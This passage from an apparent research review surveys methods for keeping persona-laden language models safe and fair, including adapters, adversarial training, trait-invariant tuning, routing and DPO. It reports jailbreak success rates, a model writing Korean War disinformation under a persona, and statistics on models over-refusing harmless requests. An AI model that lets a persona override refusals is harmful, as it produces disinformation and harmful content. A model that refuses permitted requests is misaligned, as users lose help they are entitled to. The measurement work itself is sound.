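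Baines and colleagues used a definition of agreeableness that includes altruism as well as trust and compliance. A less altruistic assistant may be less likely to refuse a request that would hurt someone. That would explain their result, though they didn't test it separately.

This resolution is less certain for the PersonaFuse conversations in Cheung and Yang's first experiment. Cheung and Yang describe the users in these conversations as disagreeable, but Tang and colleagues, who created the data, intended the trait labels to describe the replies.

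Baines and colleagues also tried to improve safety by adding adapters together. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on WildJailbreak, which contains disguised harmful requests and harmless requests that look suspicious. An adapter that raised agreeableness reduced compliance with harmful requests but increased refusals of harmless ones. One that raised conscientiousness had little effect on either. The two together reduced compliance with harmful requests and only slightly increased refusals of harmless ones.

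The conscientiousness adapter alone did little to prevent unnecessary refusals, so adding the adapters' separate effects wouldn't predict this result. The benefit may depend on the chosen scales or on an interaction between the adapters, so a developer using another model would need to test the combination again. These tests varied the request but not the demographic group of the person making it.

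*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that an agreeable assistant can be safe. The researchers trained models on 66 short statements about agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability. For example, the model had to disagree with "I insult people". None of the statements mentioned a harmful request.

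The training is adversarial. Before each set of weight updates, the program searches for a small change $\delta$ to the model's activations that pushes it towards the wrong answer, then trains the model to give the right answer anyway:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon} \; \mathcal{L}_\theta\big(f(x) + \delta\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ stands for the activations produced by statement $x$, and $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the change. In Qwen3-8B, this cut the success rate of direct harmful requests and five kinds of jailbreak to nearly zero, with little loss on tests of knowledge and mathematics.

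The model also became more cautious, refusing 66% of a set of harmless requests that sound harmful, up from 53%. A model given the same kind of adversarial training on actual harmful requests did much worse, refusing 99%. Merzouk and colleagues tested resistance to attacks, general ability and unnecessary refusals, but did not compare demographic groups. The method also seems a poor fit for an angry persona, because it trains the model to firmly deny that it insults people.

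### Holding refusals constant across traits

Another approach is to specify directly what should stay the same. *Making Your LLMs More Objective* (Cao, 2026) studied how traits in a system prompt, such as "deeply empathetic" or "extremely agreeable", change which requests a model refuses. One request was for an article falsely claiming that South Korea alone started the Korean War. Llama-3.2-3B refused when given no trait but complied under 8 of 12 traits, including "deeply empathetic".

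Average refusal rates can hide such changes. A model might refuse 80 of 100 requests both with and without a trait, even though the trait made it accept ten requests it used to refuse and refuse ten it used to accept. Cao therefore also measured the flip rate, the share of requests for which a trait changes the decision. In this example it would be 20%.

The proposed remedy, Trait-Invariant Safety Tuning, trains a LoRA adapter so that the model with a trait behaves like the original model without one:

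$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\tau}\Big[\, d\big(\Phi(f_\theta(x,\tau)),\; \Phi(f_{\theta_0}(x,\tau_0))\big) \Big]$$

- $x$ is a request, $\tau$ is a trait and $\tau_0$ means no trait.
- $f_\theta$ is the model being trained, and $f_{\theta_0}$ is the same model with its adapter switched off.
- $\Phi$ selects what to compare, such as the reply or the activations, and $d$ measures the difference.

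The training data contains 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests. With only harmful ones, the model could do well by refusing everything.

Matching the whole reply would remove the persona along with its effect on safety. The preferred version of the method therefore compares only part of the activations. Cao measured how each of 12 traits shifts the activations on harmful requests at one layer, and found that four directions captured 77% to 79% of the variation among these shifts. The loss penalises differences only along those directions:

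$$C = \frac{\big\lVert \big(h_\theta(x,\tau) - h_{\theta_0}(x,\tau_0)\big)\,U^\top \big\rVert^2}{\lVert h_{\theta_0}(x,\tau_0) \rVert^2 + \epsilon}$$

The rows of $U$ are the four directions, $h$ is the activation vector, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. As a simpler example, suppose activations have only two numbers, a trait shifts them by (3, 4), and $U$ contains only the first axis. The numerator is then 3² = 9, and the shift of 4 adds nothing to the penalty. If the original vector has a length of 10, the penalty is 0.09.

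The table gives percentages before and after this training.

| Measure | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3.5-4B | Gemma-4-E2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 71.4 → 77.8 | 93.9 → 97.4 | 77.0 → 91.8 |
| Flip rate, harmful requests | 12.4 → 5.7 | 9.1 → 4.0 | 18.1 → 4.7 |
| Harmless requests refused | 14.0 → 15.5 | 22.0 → 23.0 | 25.4 → 24.1 |
| Flip rate, harmless requests | 11.4 → 4.5 | 21.0 → 7.5 | 20.3 → 7.7 |
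| General ability | 52.8 → 52.7 | 69.5 → 70.0 | 69.9 → 69.9 |

Flip rates fell by more than half in every case, with almost no loss of general ability. They also fell for three traits that the training left out, though that is a small sample. When Cao used four random directions in Llama instead, the flip rate on harmful requests still dropped from 12.4% to 8.5%, so part of the benefit doesn't depend on finding the right directions. But the random version also refused 22% of harmless requests, which is a strong reason to prefer the measured directions.

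A more serious concern for anyone building an emotional persona is that the method could weaken the persona itself. It penalises the directions in which traits differ most, and these may well affect tone as well as safety. Cao didn't measure tone, but in one example Llama was assigned different traits and asked how a researcher could get access to classified documents. It gave 10 distinct replies before this training and 3 after. This suggests that some of the persona was lost, since a paediatrician and a hacker should at least word their answers differently.

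The traits in these experiments also came from prompts. A developer training a persona into an adapter could try using the base model's behaviour as the target, but the experiments don't show whether that would work.

The 15 traits in the study are professional roles, adversarial roles and personality traits; none is a demographic group. Researchers could apply the same loss to identical requests from a Muslim user and a Christian user, but a lower flip rate across personality traits is not evidence that a model treats those two users alike.

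### Choosing adapters to suit the message

A persona may do less damage if the model uses it only in some situations. Someone grieving may want warmth, while someone asking about a drug dose mainly needs care and precision. Tang and colleagues built PersonaFuse to make this choice automatically. It has ten LoRA adapters on a fixed Llama-3.1-8B model, one for the high end and one for the low end of each Big Five trait.

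A small language model reads the user's message and turns it into a vector $h$. Each adapter $i$ has its own learned vector $e_i$, and the router gives that adapter the weight

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(\cos(h, e_i)/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{10} \exp(\cos(h, e_j)/T)}$$

The ten weights add up to 1. The temperature $T$ controls how strongly the router favours the best matches, and Tang and colleagues set $T$ to 1.

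At that setting, the router blends all ten adapters and can't switch any of them off, so an anxious user would still get some of the high-neuroticism adapter. Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1, so even an adapter that matches perfectly while the other nine are exact opposites gets only 45% of the weight. In a more ordinary case, where two adapters match perfectly and the other eight have a similarity of 0, the two would get 20% each and the other eight would share the remaining 60%.

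Training has three stages. First, each adapter learns from replies that show its trait. Then the adapters stay fixed while the router learns to move each message's vector toward those of the traits that suit the message and away from the others. Finally, the adapters and the router train together.

Tang and colleagues tested safety with SafetyBench, which has 11,435 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as illegal activities, health and privacy.

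| Training | SafetyBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on plain replies | 58.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on PersonaFuse replies | 55.7% |
| Ten adapters, one chosen at random | 52.4% |
| Ten adapters, five chosen at random | 58.2% |
| PersonaFuse | 59.1% |

Of the two models trained on PersonaFuse replies, the one that used the adapters and router scored 3.4 points higher on safety than the one with ordinary fine-tuning. It also scored 60.6 on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding, while the ordinary model scored 37.9. Choosing adapters at random gave worse results on both tests, which suggests that the router's choices matter.

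The comparison has no score for Llama before fine-tuning, so it doesn't show whether PersonaFuse preserved the original model's safety. In four of the seven categories behind the average, PersonaFuse scored lower than ordinary fine-tuning on plain replies. Three of these differences were smaller than 1 point, but accuracy on privacy and property questions was 59.9% with PersonaFuse and 63.1% with ordinary fine-tuning. A model that picks the safe answer from a list may also still write a harmful one, so this test is a weaker check on safety than testing the model's replies to actual requests.

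Accuracy on the "unfairness and bias" questions, which test whether a model recognises unfair statements or behaviour, rose from 52.2% to 55.5%. Tang and colleagues didn't compare how the system treats different demographic groups.

The router could even create a new gap. If a message mentions that the user is 75, the router may mix the adapters differently, and the user may get a more soothing but less precise answer. This would be easy to check because the ten weights are visible. A researcher could change only the user's age, see whether the weights change, and compare the accuracy of the replies.

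### Teaching a model to ignore who is asking

Fang and colleagues found that some models understood emotions better when the user had an advantaged profile, so they built a preference dataset to make models less sensitive to irrelevant details about the user.

The researchers took questions from Tulu 3, a public collection of training data, and attached a randomly chosen user profile to each. A language model wrote several answers to each question. Each pair consisted of a preferred answer, which had to be correct and unaffected by the profile, and a rejected answer, which was wrong. According to the main text, the preferred answer also had to say that the profile was irrelevant. The paper's two descriptions of the process differ in some details, but both report about 500 pairs.

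The researchers left out questions about emotion so the models couldn't memorise the kind of question on the test. They then trained two small models on the pairs with DPO, changing all the weights instead of using an adapter. In the table, a positive gap means the model was more accurate for advantaged users.

| Model | General knowledge | Following instructions | Understanding emotions | Gap (points) |
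|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, before | 55.7% | 59.5% | 53.3% | 5.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B, after | 62.4% | 55.4% | 63.7% | −2.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, before | 59.6% | 60.9% | 59.1% | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, after | 66.4% | 58.8% | 60.3% | 0.4 |

The gap shrank in both models, though in Gemma it also changed direction. The training also lowered instruction-following scores by 2 to 4 points. Fang and colleagues call the results preliminary, which seems right because the emotion test has only a few dozen questions, so each question is worth 2 or 3 points, and they give no margins of error for the change in the gap.

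Training on the pairs may also have made the models more accurate overall, besides teaching them to ignore profiles. Each pair ranked a correct answer above a wrong one, and general knowledge scores rose by nearly 7 points. A control trained on the same questions and answers without profiles would show how much of the reduction in the gap comes from this general improvement.

Since the advantaged and disadvantaged profiles differ in many ways at once, the result doesn't show that a gap between men and women, or between Black and White users, shrank. Also, neither model had an emotional persona. To find out whether the pairs can correct a warm model, researchers would need to measure the gap in the base model, after warmth training, and after training on the pairs.

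Training a model to ignore a user's profile can also make it ignore details that matter. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers removed questions whose answers depend on the profile, so the training data included no cases where the model should use it. A companion app trained this way might disregard a user's age when asked about a safe dose of a medicine.
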